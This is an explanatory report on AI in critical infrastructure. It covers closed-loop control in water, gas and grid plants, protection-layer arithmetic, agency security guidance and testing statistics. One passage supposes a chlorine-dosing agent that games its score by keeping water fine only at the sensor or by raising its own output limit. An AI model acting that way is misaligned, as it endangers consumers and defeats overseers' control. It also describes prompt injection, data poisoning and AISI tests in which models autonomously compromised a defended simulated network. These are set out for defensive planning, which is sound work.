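# Secure design, testing, resilience and emergency shutdown as risk controls for AI in critical infrastructure

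## How AI is used in critical infrastructure and how risk is measured there

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. US policy divides it into 16 sectors. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* criticizes this list for being so broad that it includes both the power grid and casinos. Lists vary, but all include power, water and transport. In all three, computers control physical equipment, so a computer error can cause a physical accident.

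These industries have used automatic control for decades. Machine learning, in which software works out from data how to respond instead of following rules written by an engineer, is newer. In early 2024 the Mercatus Center wrote that water, power and pipelines made little use of AI. By 2026 AI was dosing chemicals at Korean water plants and running part of a Saudi gas plant, and it had ordered hydropower units to stop in one Chinese county. Most AI in the sector still only advises people. How much harm it could do depends on what equipment its output can affect and what safeguards stand between them. Safety engineers have a standard way to quantify the protection those safeguards provide.

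### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Engineers usually describe it with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table gives one use of AI at each level. It follows NCSC-NZ's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre and eight other agencies, including its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC.

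| Purdue level | What sits there | An example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Sensor readings supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that each run one piece of the process | A small pre-trained model on the controller spots anomalies or helps hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Operators' screens and SCADA, the software that collects readings and sends commands for a process | A model watches the readings for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
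| 3: site-wide supervisory | Archives of past readings, site management systems | A model predicts which machine needs maintenance, or recommends an action |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | A language model streamlines business processes; another model searches plant and office data together for threats |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

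Whether an AI model can act without a human step matters more for risk than the level at which it runs. A model on a level 3 server can open a valve if its output goes straight to a controller at level 1, but not if it only displays a recommendation. Engineers call the direct arrangement a closed loop, because measurement, decision and action follow one another with no human step. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, from South Korea's public water company K-water, describes such a loop. Sensors send readings to the SCADA system, and the AI computes the best control values from them and then switches equipment such as pumps on or off.

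### How much AI advises and how much it controls

In electricity, control-centre tools mainly advise the operator, according to *Enhanced System Supervision and Control* (Dimeas, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2025), a document prepared for the European Commission. The only closed loop it reports in almost all transmission control centres is load-frequency control, a long-established form of conventional automation that adjusts generation to hold the grid's frequency steady.

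The AI now entering control rooms mostly advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks them by urgency. In July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon came ashore in Zhejiang, a dispatcher in the city of Jiaxing cleared a tripping fault with the help of Qihang, the local grid company's "virtual chief dispatcher". Despite that title, China Daily (2025) describes Qihang as an auxiliary decision-making system and reports that the human dispatcher handled the fault.

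Wrong advice from an AI system can still cause damage if people act on it. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that is adopting Google's weather model, told Utility Dive (2026) that a one-degree forecast error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. If the utility runs short of power on a very cold or very hot day, emergency power could cost it up to $100,000 an hour.

The water sector has gone further towards direct control, at least in South Korea. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how K-water doses coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt particles clump and settle. The software reads the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity of the incoming water and sorts it into one of ten types. Regression models then predict the dose, and the system injects it and corrects it using measurements of water quality. The analysis repeats every one to five minutes.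 For chlorine, the inputs include the water's temperature and residual chlorine, and the models estimate how long the water will stay in the basin and how much chlorine will evaporate. Operators used to set doses with laboratory tests and reference tables, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change.

K-water tried the system at its Hwaseong plant, and Shin lists it as established at 43 plants. That figure counts the plants where K-water has built the system, but doesn't show how many hours a day each one doses without an operator's approval. Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in chemical dosing at Hwaseong as minimal, at a plant with 25 employees who work in teams of four. Visitors from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) also saw AI running inlet valves and filtration there. The city of Daejeon scheduled its own automatic coagulant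 system for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

The clearest example from the energy industry is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents now directly control the removal of acid gas, according to their maker, the control-system company Yokogawa (2025). The agents use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error against a score. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, checked their reliability, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. It reports that the process uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the solvent that strips out the acid gas. These are the vendor's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still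 under way.

AI has begun to control power grids directly in trials and pilots. In a 2025 trial in Shenzhen, AI software detected a simulated fault at a 110-kilovolt substation, worked out a restoration plan and switched to backup power within 17 seconds, according to Shine's *China's first AI-powered self-healing power grid system successfully tested*. In a pilot in Xinchang County, an AI dispatch agent responded to a real event on 12 June 2026. When surplus solar power began to flow backwards through the local network, the agent ordered hydropower units to halt and changed the operating mode of five lines, according to *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

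Nobody has a good count of how much AI in critical infrastructure advises operators and how much controls equipment directly. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), based on a survey of over 175 decision-makers, puts the share of utilities deploying AI "at scale" at 62 percent, made up of 45 percent with broad deployment across several sites and 17 percent who call their deployment mature. But the survey question covers AI in industrial operations generally, so it doesn't distinguish a camera that checks for hard hats from a controller that opens valves. Cisco also sells the networks that such projects need. Deloitte reports "physical AI / closed-loop systems" separately, at 18 percent of respondents compared with 42 percent for machine learning, but its respondents are manufacturers.

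Other evidence suggests that the use of AI in the energy sector is still unsettled. EPRI has collected 260 possible uses across the sector and asked utilities to rate them by priority (Tuohy, 2025, *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*). Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* catalogues the AI in grid-control software and warns that vendors may overstate what their products do, but the laboratory has not tested any of the vendors' claims. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI because the extent of its use "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported.

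The share of infrastructure AI that controls equipment is unknown. It is probably small but probably growing, since S&P Global found that energy companies put more emphasis than other industries on uses that need little or no human intervention.

### Error, attack and agents that act against intent

AI can cause harm in infrastructure when it makes mistakes, when an attacker targets or uses it, or when it pursues a goal its operators did not want. Protections against one of these do not always work against the others.

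Error is the most common risk. A model drifts when the plant or its inputs move away from the data it learned from, and ASD's ACSC and its partners note that a change in the production process can be enough. Unfamiliar conditions cause a more severe form of the same problem. K-water trains on one to three years of operating data and sensibly has separate models for heavy rain, high turbidity and algae, but a storm worse than any in those years would still fall outside the training data. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent", but a plant manager would need to know what that extent is.

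Language models can also fabricate output, making false statements that sound plausible. EPRI tested models from 2025 on questions about the power sector and found accuracy below 50 percent in some open-ended cases, as the American Public Power Association reported. Newer models would probably do better, but ASD's ACSC and its partners hold that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. False alarms also do harm, because they wear operators down and can interrupt service by stopping the plant unnecessarily.

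An attacker can manipulate an AI system by corrupting its training data, falsifying the sensor readings it depends on, or hiding instructions in text that a language model will read (prompt injection). An attacker can also use the system's connections to reach the plant, since a link that sends plant data to a vendor's cloud may also let an intruder in. After an incident, utilities may struggle to tell an attack from an error. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who doubts that the typical utility could reconstruct which inputs an AI system had used, which actions it took and why.

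The remaining source of harm is an AI agent that acts against its operator's intent without an attacker or a malfunction in the usual sense. For example, a dosing agent scored on steady chlorine readings and low chemical use might learn to run the pumps so that the water is fine at the sensor but not elsewhere. With wider access, it might raise its own output limit to improve its score. This kind of harm is hard to separate from error, because a badly chosen score is also a design mistake.

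The risk of an AI system working against its operators comes mainly from agents that can plan, use tools and change settings, since a regression model that produces one number has very little room to do so. Utilities are starting to buy such agents. Santee Cooper intends to have them carry out multi-step processes on their own, but declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. None of the accounts of the Korean, Saudi and Chinese systems above reports an agent working against its operators, so for infrastructure the concern is so far based on reasoning, not reported cases. It still deserves a separate heading because such an agent could interfere with the protections themselves, as an attacker could and a drifting model does not.

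### Safe states and the arithmetic of protection

A safe state is a condition of the process in which the hazard is absent or contained, typically with a valve closed or a pump stopped. A protective function brings the process to its safe state when the process crosses a limit. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Functional safety, as defined in IEC 61508, the international standard for control and protection equipment, is the part of safety that depends on this equipment working correctly.

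The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function does not work when that occasion comes. A function with a PFD of 0.01 fails, on average, one time in a hundred. For simple hardware engineers can estimate the figure. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks at random λ times a year, and nobody notices until technicians test it, which they do every T years. A valve that sticks between two tests stays stuck, on average, for half the interval, so

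PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

as long as λ × T is small. A valve that sticks once in fifty years and gets a test every year has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01.

With several independent layers of protection, an accident needs all of them to fail on the same occasion:

accident frequency = frequency of dangerous events × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

In a hypothetical water plant, an AI controller sets the rate at which a pump doses chlorine into the supply. A dangerous command is one for a dose high enough to harm people who drink the water, whatever the reason for it, and the controller issues one a year. A simple output limiter between the controller and the pump cuts any request down to a fixed maximum, but fails one time in ten. Further along the pipe, a separate chlorine sensor with its own logic stops the pump if the concentration goes too high. This small safety instrumented system, called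 the trip, fails one time in a hundred.

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

Over a thousand years, there would be a thousand dangerous commands. The limiter would stop 900, and the trip would stop 99 of the remaining 100, leaving one that causes an accident.

A plant with an accident rate of one in a thousand years can have an accident in any year. Over a working life of thirty years, the chance is about 3 percent. A company with 43 such plants, as many as K-water lists, would expect an accident at one of them about every 23 years.

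All three inputs are assumptions, and the first, the number of dangerous commands a year, is the least certain. Engineers can look up the failure rate of a tested valve, but the equivalent figure for an AI controller is much harder to find. Shin reports savings in chemicals, electricity and maintenance, but no rate of wrong doses. A learned controller also doesn't fail at random, the way a valve sticks. The same unusual water tends to produce the same wrong dose, so a plant could go years without a dangerous command and then have five in a week. An annual average is even less useful for attacks, because the attacker chooses when they happen.

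The last factor in the multiplication is the chance that the trip fails given that the limiter has already failed. It equals one in a hundred only if the limiter's failure does not make the trip more likely to fail.

### Four views and two kinds of shutdown

Four approaches to keeping AI in infrastructure safe relate to this calculation in different ways. Advocates of security by design want engineers to remove weaknesses while specifying and building the system, so that fewer dangerous commands arise and an attacker has fewer ways to reach the limiter and the trip. Advocates of pre-deployment testing want evidence of how the controller behaves, including under attack, before it can affect the real process. Testing doesn't fix a controller by itself, but it can show whether the "one a year" estimate is roughly right and keep a bad controller out of service. Resilience engineers work mostly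 on what the calculation leaves out, which is how long homes go without safe water after a failure and how the plant recovers. Advocates of reliable emergency shutdown focus on the protection layers, adding new ones or lowering the PFD of existing ones.

A shutdown can stop either the plant or the AI. A plant shutdown stops all or part of the physical process, as the trip does when it stops the dosing pump. An AI shutdown stops the model or cuts off access to it, whatever happens to the process, and this is the kind at issue in the British dispute over an off switch. Suppose the controller at the invented plant orders ten times the normal dose, the limiter fails, and someone then switches off the model. The pump may well keep running at the last rate it received until the trip, an operator or a fallback controller (a simpler, well-understood system that takes over from the AI) changes it.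 The AI shutdown prevents the next dangerous command but doesn't undo the one already sent. It also means somebody has to dose the water by hand, at the slower pace that Shin gives for manual work. Stopping the pump ends the overdose whether or not the model is still running, but the water that follows gets no chlorine.

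## The case for building security into the design

Government cyber agencies mostly want vendors and utilities to remove weaknesses before a system goes into service. A utility can't rewrite a vendor's software after it arrives and can seldom shut down a treatment works to install a patch. If the vendor removes a weakness before delivery, no plant that buys the product has to deal with it.

NCSC-NZ, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners applied this view to AI in their voluntary joint guidance of 3 December 2025. Its four principles roughly follow the steps a utility would take in taking up an AI project.

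### The joint guidance, principle by principle

The first principle is to understand AI before installing it. ASD's ACSC and its partners list the ways AI can go wrong in OT. Their firmest statement is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. They mean functional safety, so their statement rules out a language model that decides when to stop a chlorine pump, but not one that explains alarms to an operator. They do not say this about small predictive models like K-water's.

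Understanding AI also means checking its security at each stage of its life. The stages, which the agencies take from earlier guidelines by CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), are secure design, secure procurement or development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The utility has to decide how to divide responsibilities among the AI's maker, the OT supplier, any integrator and its own staff. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI gives advice for the same stages. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, used the code as the basis for TS 104 223, a technical specification that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners refer utilities to both documents but concede that international AI standards mostly fit office IT, so an engineer still has to work out much of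 what the requirements mean for a valve controller.

Operators need training too, because people who rely on AI lose the skill of running the plant by hand. The agencies suggest teaching them to check the AI's output against other sensors and against what they can see and hear.

Under the second principle, a utility should check whether an established technique would do the job before it uses AI in OT, because AI adds hardware, software and connections that an attacker can use. The agencies give the fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. To count as a success, the model has to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. False alarms must also be rare, and the data transfer must not take more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth.

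Vendors come into this decision as well. Some OT devices now arrive with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell utilities to demand:

- a list of the product's software components, and an account of where its AI models run
- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- the option of running the product on site, without constant access to the vendor's cloud
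- control over when the AI features are on or off

A large power company can probably get these terms, but a small water utility buying one controller from a global supplier may have to accept the standard contract.

The agencies also want utilities to protect the plant data itself. Network diagrams and safety logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Even momentary pressure or flow readings can persist in statistical form inside a model that a vendor trained on them.

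The third principle is governance and assurance. Senior managers have to back the rules, engineers and security staff have to help write them, and auditors have to check that people follow them. The agencies want AI to go through the security procedures that already cover the rest of the plant, and to run on test equipment before it touches the live process. They also want the utility to set thresholds at which it returns to control without AI. They acknowledge that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of these industries, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions.

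The fourth principle is to build in oversight and failsafes. Humans remain responsible for safety, so the utility keeps an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them, logs the AI's inputs and outputs, and plans how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, for instance with a fallback controller. The agencies would limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also call incidents inevitable, so they do not present secure design as enough by itself.

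The advice on human oversight is hard to follow literally. K-water's coagulant system repeats its analysis every one to five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each dose would get between 288 and 1,440 requests a day and would soon approve them without looking. The agencies' more detailed suggestion is more practical. They suggest setting thresholds or comparing with other sensors, and bringing in a person only when a command crosses a threshold or the sensors disagree.

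Both worked examples in the guidance concern predictive maintenance, where the model only reads plant data and a person acts on the result. The guidance contains many warnings for a utility planning a closed loop, but no example to follow. The agencies also do not estimate how much any of their measures would reduce the risk.

### Engineering choices at the dosing plant

The worked examples leave out closed loops like the one in the invented water plant, where an AI controller sets the rate of a chlorine pump. The designer of such a plant first has to decide whether to use AI. Conventional controllers can already dose chlorine in proportion to the flow of water and correct the dose from a chlorine sensor. K-water's software reacts to changes in the water faster than operators with laboratory tests did, but the designer should also compare the AI with an ordinary feedback controller. AI could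 do better where the water changes quickly and spends hours in a basin, because a feedback controller responds only after the sensor has detected the error. If the AI would save only a few percent of the chlorine bill, the plant is probably better off without it.

If the AI is worth having, the designer has to decide where it runs, and the agencies' preference for one-way data flow largely determines the answer. They favour systems in which the plant pushes data out and nothing outside has standing access to OT. The strictest version is a data diode, a hardware link with only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. No signal can travel back, whatever software is running at either end. With a diode in place, a model in a vendor's cloud can advise a person but can't control a pump, so any closed-loop control has to run inside the plant.

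A model running inside the plant will still need updates. If the vendor trains new versions on exported data and sends them back over the network, the plant has reopened the path that the diode closed. A technician can instead carry each version in by hand, check the vendor's digital signature and test the model on spare equipment before installing it. However, a model updated four times a year will drift further than one updated every night. That is probably acceptable for a plant whose water changes with the seasons, but a plant whose water changes quickly would lose more accuracy.

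Network segmentation divides the systems that are still connected into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder in one zone has to break in again to reach the next. At the hypothetical plant, the office computers, the AI server and the pump controller would each have their own zone. The trip that stops the pump when chlorine is too high would ideally have no connection through which anyone could change it.

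Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access it needs. The AI server needs to write only one number, the requested dose, so it doesn't need permission to change the limiter's maximum, the trip's threshold, the logs or its own training data. If the designer withholds those permissions, an attacker who takes over the server doesn't get them either, and an agent can't raise its own limit to improve its score. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US have warned about AI agents with overly broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Problems are also harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the AI should appear in the logs under its own identity. Investigators could then tell its commands from an operator's, which would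 help them reconstruct what happened, something one expert doubted a typical utility could do.

A hard limit on the output is one of the cheapest of these measures, but it is easy to get wrong. Say the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which takes 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. The designer caps the pump at 4 kilograms an hour, so the dose can't exceed 4 milligrams per litre. At night the flow falls to 400 cubic metres an hour, but the cap stays where it was. The AI can now dose up to

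4,000 grams per hour ÷ 400 cubic metres per hour = 10 grams per cubic metre

or 10 milligrams per litre, without ever reaching the cap. The designer really needs to cap the concentration, which means calculating the maximum pump rate from the flow. The limiter then depends on a flow meter, which can fail and whose readings an attacker can falsify. It also needs a minimum, because water with too little chlorine can carry disease. And the trip has to override that minimum, or the limiter would restart a pump that the trip had just stopped. All of this fits in a short conventional program that an engineer can read and check line by line, which nobody can do with a learned controller.

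The plant also has to protect its training data from poisoning, in which an attacker inserts errors for the model to learn. Someone with access to the plant's archive might lower the recorded chlorine readings by a few percent, and a model trained on them would learn to add too much. In October 2025, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported after work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. That research dealt with large language models, and a regression with a handful of inputs is much easier to inspect. Still, the plant should keep copies of the archive that nobody can overwrite, and compare the readings with water samples that technicians test by hand. It should also run every new model on a fixed set of past cases and check whether the doses have changed. A shift small enough to pass for sensor noise might get through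 these checks, and the limiter would then have to contain it.

Prompt injection becomes a threat if the plant adds a language-model assistant that reads maintenance notes and suppliers' emails, any of which could contain hidden instructions. A regression model that takes in only numbers does not face this threat. Filters catch some hidden instructions, but a designer shouldn't count on them to catch all of them. It is safer to give the assistant no means of sending commands to the plant. A successful injection then produces bad advice, which can still do damage if the operator believes it.

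In the calculation for this plant, most of these measures affect the number of dangerous commands. Halving that number, from one a year to one every two years, would also halve the accident rate, from one in 1,000 years to one in 2,000. Segmentation and least privilege also protect the limiter and the trip, which offer no protection if an intruder can rewrite them. But no utility has published figures that show whether halving is realistic, and the best evidence on what secure design can achieve comes from ordinary software.

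### Android's move to memory-safe code

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory it should be using, and an attacker can often exploit that to run their own code. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers must avoid such mistakes themselves. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler, which turns the programmer's code into a working program, rejects most of them before the program runs. Google chose to write new Android code in memory-safe languages rather than try to rewrite all the old code.

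The share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory-safety flaws fell steadily from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and Google (2025) reported that it dropped below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. Google gives 70 percent as the industry norm. The company published the 2025 figure about two months before the end of the year, but expected little change because it works to a 90-day patching window.

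A share can fall just because other kinds of flaw have become more common, so the density of flaws is a better measure. Vander Stoep (2025), of Google's Android team, reports that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws as the same amount of its C and C++ code. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because all the code is in one product from one company, although Google didn't assign code to languages at random. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. That probably explains some of the thousandfold difference, but it is unlikely to explain much of it.

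Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". In 2025 Google found a memory-safety flaw in one such section, in image-decoding software, that could have let an attacker run code remotely. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw never reached a public release. Android's memory allocator, which is built to resist this kind of attack, would also have made it unexploitable. So even in the best case for secure design, Google kept a second layer of protection, and it was useful. Android still has many other flaws. Its November 2026 update fixed 216, including a critical one that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on anything (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*).

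There are good reasons to doubt that a learned model would show a similar improvement. A memory-safety flaw has an exact definition, so a compiler such as Rust's can check every line of code for it, but a wrong dose has no such definition because the right dose depends on the water. A programmer can also find and correct a faulty line, whereas a model's behaviour comes from all its learned numbers together, and retraining it to fix one error can introduce another elsewhere. Language models pose a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which is which.

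Change would also be slower, because a plant may run the same controller for decades, while Google updates Android every month. Even for conventional software, a vendor that switched to Rust today would take many years to change what is installed in the water sector.

The Android result applies directly to the ordinary code around a model, such as the program that receives sensor data or the limiter itself. It also supports the more general strategy of making a class of error impossible instead of asking people to avoid it. The data diode and the limit on concentration work in a similar way at the dosing plant, since neither relies on the model behaving well.

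### Two findings from late 2026

Two British government bodies published evidence within eight days of each other on the separate question of how far good design can hold off attackers who use AI.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, but said it had seen almost nothing that good security practice could not prevent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with widely available hacking software and cheap AI models, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. An AI agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Current agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might not be.

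On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many of the defensive practices that the agencies recommend and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models, and two of them compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

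| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit how much they help the public with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. But they had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

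Zero Energy represents the office IT of a fictional research company, which is levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. The test therefore didn't measure whether an AI model could get from there to a pump or a breaker.

Another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a milder conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though Irregular and AISI may well mean different things by "hardened". GPT-6 Astra also scored 52 percent on Irregular's tasks in evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. That suggests a security team might have made a real difference in AISI's test, but nobody has yet run the test with one.

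The NCSC's and AISI's findings are compatible because they concern different attackers and targets. The NCSC described real attackers using cheap tools against organisations that had neglected basic security. AISI tested some of the strongest models against a network that had basic security in place but nobody defending it. The NCSC could also report only on attacks it knew about. Attacks that get past good practice are also more likely to go unnoticed, so the share of attacks that good practice would stop may be lower than the NCSC's finding suggests.

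The weaker attackers are also likely to catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the gap stays the same, open models will have similar abilities between March and June 2027. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and partly blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published with the AISI result, says the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

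For a water utility, this affects which design measures to pay for first. Installing patches and deleting forgotten accounts still stops most of the attackers the NCSC sees, and costs little. But a designer should now assume that a capable attacker can get into the office network. That makes the one-way link, the separate zone for the pump controller and a dose limit that nobody can change remotely more valuable, because they still work after a break-in. Monitoring becomes more valuable too. A small waterworks with nobody watching its network at night has much the same gap in its defences as Zero Energy had.

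## The case for testing before deployment

Good design gives a utility reason to expect few failures, but it doesn't show how many there will be. The accident calculation for the hypothetical dosing plant assumed one dangerous command a year, which was a guess. Advocates of pre-deployment testing want to replace such guesses with measurements before a system can do any harm. British ministers are among them, judging by the evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

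### The stages of a test programme

The utility should start by writing down the conditions in which the AI may run, which engineers call the operational design domain. At the dosing plant, these would be ranges for flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness, and a list of the sensors that must be working. The utility should also record how often each condition occurs, because tests that ignore this give a misleading failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers' existing test cases often don't follow the real distribution of operating conditions. For example, a plant with 5,000 old cases, nearly all from mild summer days, has hardly tested its controller for winter.

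In the next stage, simulation, the controller sends its commands to a software model of the plant, so engineers can run the same storm many times without harming anyone. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest starting with crude test systems, because engineers can repeat those tests quickly, and moving to realistic ones as the AI matures.

Many water plants have no simulator. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds a model of a water treatment plant from a year of sensor logs, about 32 million readings taken once a second. The model predicts what the plant will do next from similar moments in the logs, so it has little relevant data for a storm unlike any recorded there. A simulator trained on logs can also treat the effects of operators' habits as properties of the water. If operators always raised the dose when the water turned cloudy, the logs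 contain almost no cases of cloudy water with a low dose. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) acknowledges that its simulator learned associations, not causes, and recommends using it only to help operators screen their options.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real control equipment to a simulated process. A rig at Idaho National Laboratory uses LEDs in place of the neutrons in a reactor core, which gives real sensors something to measure. At the dosing plant, engineers would wire the actual pump controller, limiter and trip to a computer that simulates the water. Such tests can expose faults that pure simulation misses, such as a command that arrives two seconds late or a program that sends grams to a controller expecting kilograms.

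Adversarial testers then try to make the system fail. They freeze a sensor, falsify the flow reading, add bad records to the training data and try to change the limiter's maximum. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET does some of this for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's simulators include software agents that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and its test protocol has 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, with measures of how well a system recovers. Adversarial tests find weaknesses but don't produce a failure rate, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works.

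In shadow mode, the AI receives live data and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller still runs the plant. This tests the AI on real data, which no simulator can fully match, but its decisions don't affect the plant. If it would have doubled the dose at noon, the readings at one o'clock still reflect the old controller's dose. Shadow mode therefore can't reveal whether the AI would repeatedly overcorrect in response to the effects of its own decisions.

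The last step is staged release. The AI might control one pump out of four, within narrow limits and only while an engineer is on shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, allows full deployment only after the team has tested monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous version). If a dosing controller overdoses the water, rolling it back does not remove that water from the pipes.

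Few published programmes get this far. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out much the same sequence for data-centre cooling, but its hardware tests and shadow running were still only planned. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a power-grid control room, is in use but only suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. Operators keep full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

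### A reactor trial in 2026

PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, was the first in the US licensed for fully digital instruments and controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR 1* (2025) describes a plan to build a digital twin (a software copy that follows the real reactor through its live data), train the AI on physics models and reactor data, and then test it. The physical side of the project includes both the reactor and a testbed called CERVEROS (*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, 2026).

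The researchers demonstrated a digital twin of the reactor in 2023 and secure communications with the reactor in 2025. In July 2026 they reported adjusting its power from Idaho in real time, by moving an auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations. They started with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The reactor's own safety systems kept final control throughout, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026).

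This is a sensible order, and the team gave the AI very little power to do damage. But the laboratory doesn't say how many hours the AI ran or how often it gave a wrong command, so the trial shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it would fail. Commands also went to the reactor through a cloud service, which a utility following the agencies' advice on one-way data flow would avoid.

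### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and other machines, shows that after 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. After 50 trials, it could be as high as 5.8 percent. When failures are counted per hour or per year, the same reasoning means the system must run without failure for three times the average interval between failures that the utility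 wants to prove.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| The limiter fails at most 1 time in 10 | 30 trials |
| The trip fails at most 1 time in 100 | 300 trials |
| The controller errs in at most 1 decision in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| At most one dangerous command a year | 3 years |
| At most one accident in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

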